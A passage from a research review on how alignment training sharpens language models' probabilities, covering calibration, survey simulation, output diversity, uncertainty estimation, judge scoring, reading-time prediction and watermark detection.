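Newer results depend on the type of question. Tan and colleagues tested three aligned models on five datasets, four of them with free-form answers. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability in 13 of 15 comparisons, but its ECE was still between 0.15 and 0.48.

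On multiple-choice questions, stated confidence was usually less well calibrated than uncorrected token probabilities. *SupportCal* reports an average ECE of 0.38 for stated confidence on MedMCQA, compared with 0.32 for token probabilities. On MathQA, the figures were 0.52 and 0.26. Asking each question five times and combining the answers reduced the ECE of stated confidence to 0.30 on MedMCQA and 0.41 on MathQA.

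Zollo and colleagues chose the best of ten prompts for their reasoning models, but stated confidence still had an average ECE of 0.27, worse than the 0.20 for the token probabilities of the whole response. Without further training, stated confidence is therefore useful only when nothing better is available. Training with calibration rewards can improve it, as the previous section described.

### What each method needs

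The right choice depends mostly on what a developer has available.

| Method | Correct answers needed | Access needed | Extra work per new answer | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | Yes, from the same task | Token probabilities | Almost none | May fail on other tasks |
| Thermometer | Yes, from similar tasks | Hidden states and logits | About 0.5% more time | Needs similar tasks |
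| Temperature from a base model | No | Token probabilities from both models | Almost none | Needs a fixed set of answers |
| Scoring answers with the base model | No | Base model's weights | One pass through the base model | Fails on long reasoning |
| Agreement between two samples | No | Token probabilities or sampled text | Almost none | Misses consistent errors |
| Fine-tuning on exam questions | Yes | Model's weights | None | Sensitive to training settings |
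| Bilevel training | Yes, but not from the same task | Model's weights | None | Can reduce accuracy |
| Stated confidence | No | Text only | A short statement or second response | Often badly calibrated |

Averaging the base and aligned weights also needs no labels, but it weakens instruction-following. Temperature scaling is the obvious first choice for someone with a few hundred labeled questions from the task. Like the other methods that only rescale probabilities, though, it can't make a model much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

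Open-ended answers remain the largest gap. Luo and colleagues (2025) handle them by asking the model whether its own answer is correct and calibrating the probability of "Yes". On TruthfulQA, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct from 0.31 to 0.05. However, the method gives only one probability for the whole answer, and a long response can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong.

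## What is lost when samples should represent many people or many ideas?

Suppose 55% of people answer yes to a survey question and 45% answer no. If a user asks what most people think, a model should say yes every time, so concentrating probability on that answer helps. But if a researcher draws 1,000 samples to stand in for 1,000 respondents, about 550 should be yes. A model that gives yes a probability of 0.99 would produce about 990 yes answers, making a closely divided population look nearly unanimous.

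A writer who asks for twenty story ideas also needs variety, but the proportions don't matter as long as the ideas are good and different. Some remedies therefore work for story ideas but not for surveys.

### Simulating survey answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared language models' answers to US opinion polls with those of real respondents and found a substantial mismatch. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) combined that paper's question set, OpinionQA, with other data to make a collection of 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests. It tested how well 45 models could predict the share of people who chose each option.

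The score compares the model's error with the error of an even split across the options:

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than an even split. The even split's distance is averaged over the whole dataset; suppose it is 0.25. On the 55/45 question, the model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 is off by 0.44 and scores −76. If people had split 95 to 5, the same model would be off by only 0.04 and would score 84.

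Real models follow this pattern. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss at about 80% of the maximum possible entropy, which for two options is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Hu and colleagues estimate that the reduction in entropy lowered the average score by 1.7 points, while other effects of tuning, probably better instruction-following, raised it by 6.5 points.

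The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Ten models scored below zero. Even the best models often did worse than an even split on questions about conspiracy beliefs and manipulative personality traits. Longer reasoning didn't meaningfully improve scores, but larger models scored higher, so newer models may well do better.

The benchmark scores base models on the token probabilities they assign to the options. It scores tuned models on a distribution they write out, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%", because this proved much more accurate than their token probabilities. The tuned models' scores therefore show how well they describe a population, and samples from the same models could differ greatly from the distributions they write.

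*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) used token probabilities to compare base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, most of them collections of human answers. The tuned version was further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the tuned ones.

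The title of a later paper, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), combines the two results. One of its test prompts includes feedback that the model has produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target, and an instruction to do better. A researcher who wants survey percentages from an aligned model should therefore ask for them directly instead of drawing samples and counting them.

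### Predicting what individual people do

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict individual human responses. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of behavioral experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants press one key if a string such as "seaplane" is an English word and another key if it isn't. A model reads the transcript up to each response, including that person's earlier responses, and is scored by its log loss on the response that follows.

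One study compared base and post-trained versions of models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The difference, measured as Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation), averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, so these losses are slight, but they are very consistent. The chat format made the tuned models' predictions even worse, so the main comparison used plain text for all models.

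The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

The gap also widened across generations of Qwen models. For instruction tuning, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues attribute this to changes in post-training. But the base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the gap could have widened even if the tuned models had not become worse. The trend also comes from only one model family.

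An obvious explanation for the gap is that post-trained models are too certain. On the 55/45 question, a model with the right probabilities has an average log loss of 0.69 nats. If training raises the probability of "yes" to 0.99, the loss triples to 2.08, but accuracy stays at 55% because "yes" is still the model's top answer.

Binz and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of choices. The post-trained models were consistently less accurate than their base models, so training must also have changed which response ranked first. Excess certainty can't be the only cause of the gap, but this result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from excess certainty and how much from the change in ranking.

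The Psych-201 results seem to conflict with SimBench, where tuned models with more than 10 billion parameters usually beat their base versions. Psych-201 differs from SimBench in two ways that favor base models. Its score uses token probabilities, and its transcripts contain many earlier responses from the same person, a pattern that a base model can continue.

Sorensen and colleagues found that tuning weakens this ability to adapt to examples. On tasks such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary ability tests, where each question has one right answer, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

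Researchers often try to make simulations more realistic by describing the person in the prompt. In Psych-201, adding details such as age, nationality and education barely changed the predictions, with d between −0.02 and 0.02. In SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that models did worse at simulating specific groups than at simulating the general population. The average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are and 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. They chose questions on which groups differ widely, so the typical drop is probably smaller.

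Further training can also make models more human-like. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did on new tasks in Psych-201 (d = 0.28). It scored 8.5 on SimBench, higher than its base model but well below the ordinary instruction-tuned version, which scored 16.6.

### Random numbers, games and poems

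*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with four aligned versions of each on tasks where being predictable is a disadvantage. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favored 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their answers were much closer to uniform.

When the models wrote ten numbers in one response, the overall frequencies became more even, but the aligned models avoided repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeats. Only about 1 in 650 random sequences of ten numbers from 0 to 10 has no repeats. Random sequences typically have three repeats, as did the base models' sequences.

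The models then played rock-paper-scissors and a game of hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and always countered their most likely move. For the 70B models, the table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. "Full Tulu" adds reinforcement learning after SFT and DPO.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
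| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Testing a player against an opponent that can read its probabilities is extreme, but a patient opponent could learn some of the same habits by watching it play. For simple random choices, it is easy to avoid this problem by having a program supply the random number.

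In a poetry contest, human judges compared four-line poems by three of the 70B models on four topics. The base model's poems were judged most original on all four topics but most pleasant on none, and the judges preferred one overall on only one topic. The judges' overall preferences matched pleasantness more closely than originality, so training on people's preferences may favor pleasant poems over original ones. This is weak evidence because the contest included only five poems per model on each topic.

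### Do different models have the same ideas?

Using several models may add little variety, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real users and drew 50 responses to each request. They measured similarity in meaning by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of requests, the responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same social media motto word for word.

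Sampling at temperature 2 while filtering out improbable tokens didn't make responses much more diverse. About 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, which fits the low branching factor of aligned models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study had no suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. But two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs, for example a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief, typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. The similarity that Jiang and colleagues found is still two to three times as common as this baseline predicts.

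Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time, where responses from 25 models appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 responses that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of them, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%, so there was one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer's team tested.

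Neither team collected a usable set of human responses. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so people, like models, might choose it very often. The original study also doesn't isolate the effect of alignment training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models might resemble one another because they share training data or learned from text written by other models.

The critics also showed that the wording of a request affects how often the most common idea appears. After a plain request for a metaphor, that idea accounted for 48% of the responses they could classify. The most effective rewordings, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery, lowered this share to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the critics could classify fewer of the responses.

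### Variety that people can use

Random text is varied but useless, so a fair comparison should count only valid responses. Sorensen and colleagues created 22 tasks, each with many valid answers that a program could check. They sampled 100 responses per task and counted the distinct valid ones. The table gives averages over three model families.

| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
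| Description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

When the prompt contained only a description, the tuned models gave twice as many usable answers as the base models, because fewer than 20% of the base models' responses were valid. This advantage came almost entirely from Llama, whose tuned version averaged 24 usable answers. The tuned Gemma and Qwen models averaged only 5 or 6, because most of their valid responses were duplicates. When the prompt included three examples, the base models gave more usable answers than the tuned models.

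When human judges checked the validity of Gemma's responses to open-ended chat requests, the base model with examples again produced more distinct valid responses than the tuned model. So alignment can increase usable variety for someone who only types an instruction, but someone with access to the base model and a few good examples will usually get more usable variety by using them.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

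Most users have access only to an aligned model. For them, Zhang and colleagues, who traced part of mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, propose a prompt called verbalized sampling. It asks the model for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each with a numeric probability. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model answers a request for one joke with its most typical joke, but answers a request for a distribution of jokes with its most typical distribution, which can include many jokes. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a distribution of US state names, its stated probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. In response to ordinary requests, the model kept naming California and Texas.

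They also tested verbalized sampling on poems written by a 70B Tulu model at successive training stages. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Verbalized sampling kept it at about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's level.

Some of the benefit comes simply from asking for several answers at once, because a model can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. Human judges rated how different pairs of responses were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

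| Task | One at a time | List of five | List with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain comes from asking for a list, but for poems and stories, asking for probabilities matters more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling worked about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage in one prompt format was 93% with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling. In another format, it was 76% with the plain request and 78% with verbalized sampling.

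The standard version of verbalized sampling also lowers writing quality, though less in larger models. Asking for too many responses at once lowers quality further. In larger models, versions that add step-by-step thinking or spread the requests over several turns avoided the drop.

Very small models may be unable to follow the prompt at all. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave every outcome a probability of zero for 46 of 100 target distributions and listed only impossible outcomes for another 14.

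The probabilities are essential for surveys because a list with one yes and one no looks like an even split unless the researcher weights the answers by their stated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tried both weighted and unweighted choices when they had models play people being persuaded to donate to charity. The simulated donations were closer to those of real participants than with ordinary prompting, and GPT-4.1 did as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the real conversations. However, its replies were harder to read than real people's.

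### Training a model to match distributions

Sorensen and colleagues' method, Spectrum Tuning, fine-tunes a base model on data from more than 40 sources where many outputs are acceptable, such as survey answers, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. Each training example contains a task description followed by several outputs in random order. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it.

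The method uses ordinary log loss, so if 55% of the outputs that fit a description are "yes", the best prediction for the first output gives "yes" a probability of 0.55. On later outputs, the model can lower its loss by adjusting to the examples it has seen. Training stops after one epoch, which limits memorization.

On datasets the models hadn't trained on, Spectrum Tuning lowered the average divergence from the target distribution to 0.069, from 0.083 for the base models. It did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one. It also raised the average number of usable answers to 36.7 with a description, 42.1 with examples and 49.2 with both, more than either the base or the instruction-tuned models produced.

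The drawback of Spectrum Tuning is weaker instruction-following. The tuned models often ignored specific requirements such as "in five words", and on a set of chat requests with many such limits, they produced no more usable variety than the base model did. On standard tests of ability, they generally scored about the same as their base models and below instruction-tuned models. Spectrum Tuning is therefore better suited to simulating people or generating data than to building a general assistant.

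### Preferring rare good answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), keep the DPO loss but choose the training pairs differently. DivPO samples a pool of responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and forms two groups from the responses near the top and bottom of the reward range. It uses the most unusual response in the top group as the preferred response and the least unusual one in the bottom group as the rejected response.

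A threshold controls the trade-off between diversity and quality. If rewards range from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 20%, the preferred response must score at least 8 and the rejected one at most 2. At 0%, the method picks the best and worst responses, as DPO usually does. A higher threshold allows more unusual responses but also lets the model learn from lower-scoring ones.

When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated people with a first name, a birthplace and a job in one test, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes similar repetition in stories, where Gemma often uses the name Elara and other models often use Elias. Raising the temperature sharply lowered the quality of Llama's output. Training with DivPO made the generated details up to 30% more diverse than the original model's and up to 46% more diverse than those of a model trained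 with ordinary DPO on fresh samples.

In a second test, where models chose five keywords for a story, diversity rose by up to 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. To maintain the quality of the invented people, however, Lanchantin and colleagues had to add training pairs that contrasted valid with invalid outputs. The method also depends on a reward model that gives high scores to good but unusual answers.

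DivPO aims to make all good responses about equally likely, and the MARA method does the same by adjusting rewards. This suits story ideas and character names, but a survey simulation needs the proportions found among real people. A model that gave yes and no equal probability on every question would be nearly right when people split 55 to 45 but badly wrong when they split 95 to 5.

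## What happens to tools that read or rely on the model's probabilities?

Alignment training most harms tools that depend on how widely a model spreads its probability, such as error detectors that look for disagreement among samples. Tools that only compare two probabilities from the same model often keep working.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that people routinely use a model's confidence without checking it, for example to filter training data or choose which examples to label next. Automated agents do the same when deciding whether to act or ask. In the earlier RLHF example, answers that were right 70% of the time ended up with a probability of 0.992, so an agent that acts above 0.95 would act on all of them, including the 30% that were wrong.

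### Catching errors by repeated sampling

Semantic entropy is the entropy across groups of sampled answers that share a meaning. Ten answers in groups of five, three and two give 1.03 nats. If all ten mean the same thing, they form one group and the entropy is zero. It is zero whether the shared answer is right or wrong, so on such questions semantic entropy can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

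Sharper distributions make unanimous samples much more common. Ten samples will all give a particular answer only about 3% of the time if its probability is 0.7, but about 92% of the time if its probability is 0.992.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) counted how many of 200 TruthfulQA questions got unanimous answers from each model. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 1, with answers cut off at 40 tokens. A program grouped two answers together if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters.

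| Model | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, aligned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, aligned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT (Tulu 3) | 0.0% | 9.02 |
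| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT, DPO and RLVR (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, but the evidence is thin. In the Mistral family, the share rose from three to eight of 200 questions during DPO, and SFT had already reduced the average number of groups by about as much as DPO did. In Tulu 3, the number of groups rose after SFT. The Qwen3 developers haven't published an SFT-only version, so nobody can tell which stage caused the largest effect in the table.

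The 28.5% also depends heavily on how Liu measured it. On 50 questions, the aligned Qwen model's share of unanimous questions fell from 32% to 10% when answers could run to 100 tokens, and to 8% at 200 tokens. Character overlap measures wording more than meaning. When Liu used models that check whether two answers imply each other, all the answers fell into a single group for only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions. On the full set of 790 questions, the share was 79% with embeddings and 40% with character overlap.

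This is a single-author study, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. Liu reports that the share of questions whose sampled answers all fall into one group rises from 28% to 55% as the overlap required to count two answers as the same rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement should lower that share. Liu also advises distrusting repeated sampling on any model where the share exceeds 5%, but a fixed cutoff makes little sense when the grouping method can change the share this much.

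Cox and colleagues' comparison of a chat model with its base model independently supports the direction of the result. But agreement among answers was still a useful guide to correctness in their chat model and in the reasoning models that Zollo and colleagues tested. TruthfulQA is a hard case because its questions invite common misconceptions, which a model may repeat every time.

As a substitute, Liu suggests the average entropy of the next-token distribution while the model writes one answer, which needs no extra samples. On all 790 questions, it had an AUROC of 0.599, compared with 0.548 for semantic entropy and 0.588 for another measure of agreement, so none of these signals worked well. On 500 grade-school mathematics problems, the highest token entropy in a response had an AUROC of 0.724, but response length alone had an AUROC of 0.849. Alignment also reduces token entropy. In the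 Mistral family, it fell from 1.18 nats in the base model to 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO.

### Reading a judge's grade from its probabilities

Developers often have one model, the judge, grade the responses of another. A program usually takes the grade that the judge writes, but with access to the probabilities, it can average all the possible grades, weighting each by its probability. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives an example with GPT-4o as the judge. If the judge gives a probability of 60% to a grade of 30 and 40% to a grade of 40, the weighted grade is 34. Taking only the most probable grade would give 30, the same as for a response that the judge grades 30 with near certainty. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistent scores.

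*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the weighted average with the top grade on pairs of responses where people had marked the better one, using GPT-4o and three smaller open models as judges. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, mostly because it breaks ties. When GPT-4o graded responses one at a time from 1 to 9, its top grades tied on 17% of pairs in one benchmark, and the weighted average picked the better response in 72% of those. For Llama 3.1 8B, 35% of pairs tied, and the weighted average was right on 69% of them.

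Probabilities also help with position bias, the tendency of a judge to favor a response because it comes first or second. Researchers usually show the judge each pair of responses in both orders. When Llama 3.1 8B chose between "better", "equal" and "worse", picking a verdict in each order and then combining the two verdicts was 56.7% accurate. Averaging the probabilities over both orders before picking a verdict was 73.1% accurate.

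Sharpening removes much of this advantage and can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gives response A grades of 30, 40 and 50 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and response B grades of 30 and 40 with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. The weighted grades are 39 for A and 35.5 for B. If training raises every probability to the fifth power and rescales, A's grade falls to 34.8 and B's rises to 37.3, which ranks B above A.

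Wang and colleagues measured a similar narrowing caused by written reasoning rather than alignment. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation before grading single responses, the standard deviation of its grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on the same benchmark. Once the explanation supports one view, little uncertainty remains about the grade. Across the four judges, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points with the weighted average but by only 1.4 points with the most probable grade. Explanations helped the smaller judges, however, when they had to name the better of two responses directly. Without one, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark.

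Measuring how much alignment itself narrows a judge's grades is hard because base models make poor judges. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), an 8B instruction-tuned judge gave the same grade on 67% to 95% of calls, depending on the task, but its base version gave only 0 or 10. A 12B base model produced a real spread of grades when the researchers read them from its probabilities, but it failed a basic check of its judgment on all three tasks, which the tuned version passed. The researchers therefore do not attribute the differences to post-training.

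A judge's spread of grades also poorly reflects how much people disagree. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) reports that without special training, the KL divergence between judges' distributions and human ones typically exceeds 2.0. A judge that gives the majority view 99.9% when people split 55 to 45 would have a KL(people‖judge) of 2.4 nats. For one model, training on the distribution of human labels reduced the divergence to between 0.23 and 0.68 on four datasets.

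Some uses of a judge need only the order of its scores. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, consider a company that can afford to check only 5% of a model's answers. The judge says whether each answer is correct, and a program computes

score = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

The company then checks the answers with the lowest scores. If sharpening multiplied every gap between the YES and NO logits by five, a score of 0.7 would become 0.986 and a score of 0.9 would become 0.99998, but the company would still check the same answers.

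The score still leaves out information that the network contains. Gulati and Wunder trained a probe, a small predictor of correctness, on the judge's internal activations for the same prompt. In tests of three open models on two mathematics datasets, the probe caught a larger share of the errors than the score did at a 5% budget in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. However, the probe needs labeled answers, and it was less accurate on a dataset it hadn't been trained on.

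### Predicting how long people take to read a word

Psycholinguists use language models to study how people predict upcoming words. Their main measure is surprisal, the negative log of a word's probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly.

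Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested how well surprisals from 26 models predict human reading times. They first predicted reading times from the length and frequency of words, then added each model's surprisals and scored the model by how much the prediction improved. The reading times come from the Dundee data, which record the eye movements of people reading newspaper editorials, and from Natural Stories, in which readers press a key to reveal each word.

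| Model | Dundee, base | Dundee, tuned | Natural Stories, base | Natural Stories, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.33 | 8.97 | 6.41 | 7.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.44 | 9.13 | 5.44 | 5.93 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.21 | 8.67 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 | 11.18 | 7.61 | 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.53 | 9.06 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 | 9.93 | 8.91 | 6.45 | 5.83 |

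Kuribayashi and colleagues report in their abstract that tuned models are often worse at simulating reading, but their direct comparisons for surprisal are mixed. The tuned version's surprisal fits reading times better in eight of the ten comparisons for Llama 2 and Falcon, and worse in both for GPT-3. They describe Llama 2 as tending to get worse because they also tested two measures of how uncertain the model is before it sees the next word. One of these, ordinary entropy, fitted reading times worse after tuning in all six Llama 2 comparisons. On the Dundee corpus, the 7B model's score fell from 8.58 to 5.57. One would expect this if tuning narrows the distribution in ways unrelated to how readers' uncertainty varies.

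The stronger finding is that tuned models usually fit reading times worse than base models that predict text about equally well. Among base models, those that predict text less well fit reading times better. Tuning makes a model predict ordinary text less well, so it should have improved the fit considerably. Yet in 32 of 34 settings, the tuned models scored below the trend line for base models. On Dundee, for example, tuning doubled the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 76 to 153, and the tuned model scored 8.97. OPT 2.7B, a base model with a perplexity of 151, scored 9.52.

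Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, reached a compatible result with 8 base models and 17 tuned ones, mostly from other families. Instruction tuning made the models' internal representations about 6% better at predicting brain activity, but it didn't generally improve the fit to reading times.

Large base models also predict text too well to match human readers, and this is a larger problem than tuning. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute it to memory. A large model readily predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers have never learned the fact. The model can also recall a name from thousands of words earlier, which readers may have forgotten. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also fit reading times better, but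 since then the relationship has reversed. In Kuribayashi and colleagues' study, the best surprisal score on Dundee came from a base model with only 125 million parameters. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) supports using models whose predictions resemble simple counts of short word sequences.

### Scoring sentences by likelihood

Researchers can test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", or by asking it which sentence is better English. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the two methods on grammar, on predicting the last word of a sentence, and on plausibility, with pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".

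Probabilities read directly from the model generally did as well as its written judgments or better. The two agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. A model can therefore assign probabilities that follow a grammatical rule and still answer a question about that rule wrongly, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule.

At least five of the six models that Hu and Levy tested had gone through instruction tuning, so comparing likelihoods still worked after tuning. One reason may be that such comparisons cancel out any change that affects both options equally. If tuning shifts half of a model's probability from continuing the sentence to opening with "Sure", the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" both halve, and "arrow" remains more likely by the same ratio. However, the study doesn't compare models before and after tuning,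 and Li and colleagues' test on story endings showed that RLHF can also change which words are more likely than others.

Scores that depend on the size of a probability are less reliable. A tuned model's perplexity on ordinary text is a poor measure of its knowledge of language, as the doubling of Llama 2 7B's perplexity shows.

Written answers can also be the better choice, as with the survey percentages discussed earlier. The grammar tests compare the probabilities of two strings, which a language model computes, but a survey question is about a population.

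### Detecting and watermarking machine text

A simple detector of machine-written text computes a passage's average surprisal under a language model and flags the passage if the average is low. Alignment should make detection easier. In the five-token example, the base model gave the tokens probabilities from 0.50 down to 0.05, and the aligned model gave 0.95 to the first. Text sampled from the aligned model averages 0.26 nats of surprisal per token under that model. If people choose among the five tokens at the base model's frequencies, their text averages 2.16 nats under the aligned model. A detector using the base model could not distinguish that human text from the base model's own samples, since both average 1.33 nats.

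Schaffelder and Gatt measured perplexities for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that convert to similar figures, 0.26 nats per token on its own responses and 1.95 on human ones. Responses from other small models fell in between, so a detector works less well when the text comes from a model other than the one it uses for scoring. It can also wrongly flag human text that is formulaic or famous. Oh and Linzen note that large models have probably memorized documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which would give those documents very low surprisal. Editing a machine-written passage generally raises its surprisal and makes detection less reliable.

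A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern left in the text as the model writes it. In one common design, the program uses a secret key to choose half the vocabulary as favored tokens at each position and adds a fixed amount to their logits. Anyone with the key can then count the favored tokens, which should make up about half of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text.

This works only where more than one token is plausible. Suppose two tokens are plausible at each position, and the program uses the key to pick one at random and add 2 to its logit.

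| Probabilities of the two tokens | Favored tokens in the text | Tokens needed for detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 88% | About 28 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 64% | About 215 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 50.4% | About 300,000 |

The last column gives the length at which the expected count is four standard deviations above half. Adding more to the logits would strengthen the pattern, but the model would also write its second choice more often, which can harm quality. Other designs use the key instead of ordinary random numbers when sampling, which leaves the probabilities unchanged on average. They still depend on entropy, because the key can't affect the choice when one token has all the probability. The narrowing that helps a surprisal detector therefore makes watermarks harder to detect, especially in short answers.

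### Which probabilities do commercial interfaces provide?

Anyone can compute every probability for a model with downloadable weights. Commercial interfaces provide less, and what they provide has changed. In 2023, Kuribayashi and colleagues couldn't compute entropies for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's interface didn't return the whole distribution. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because the interface then gave no token probabilities for chat models. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped returning the log probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its remaining older-style models.

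Access to token probabilities was still uneven in November 2026. Gulati and Wunder describe a commercial interface that returns log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which reads grades from a judge's first output token, excluded several commercial models because their interfaces didn't provide the necessary probabilities. Its method also requires a judge that has no reasoning mode or lets users switch it off. The range of possible grades depends on the tokenizer. Llama 3.1 70B writes a number such as 85 as a single token and can grade from 0 to 100, but Qwen2.5 splits numbers into digits, which limits it to grades from 0 to 9.

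| Use | What it needs | Is a list of the top 20 output tokens enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | Sampled text only | Not needed |
| Token entropy of an answer | The distribution at each output position | Approximately |
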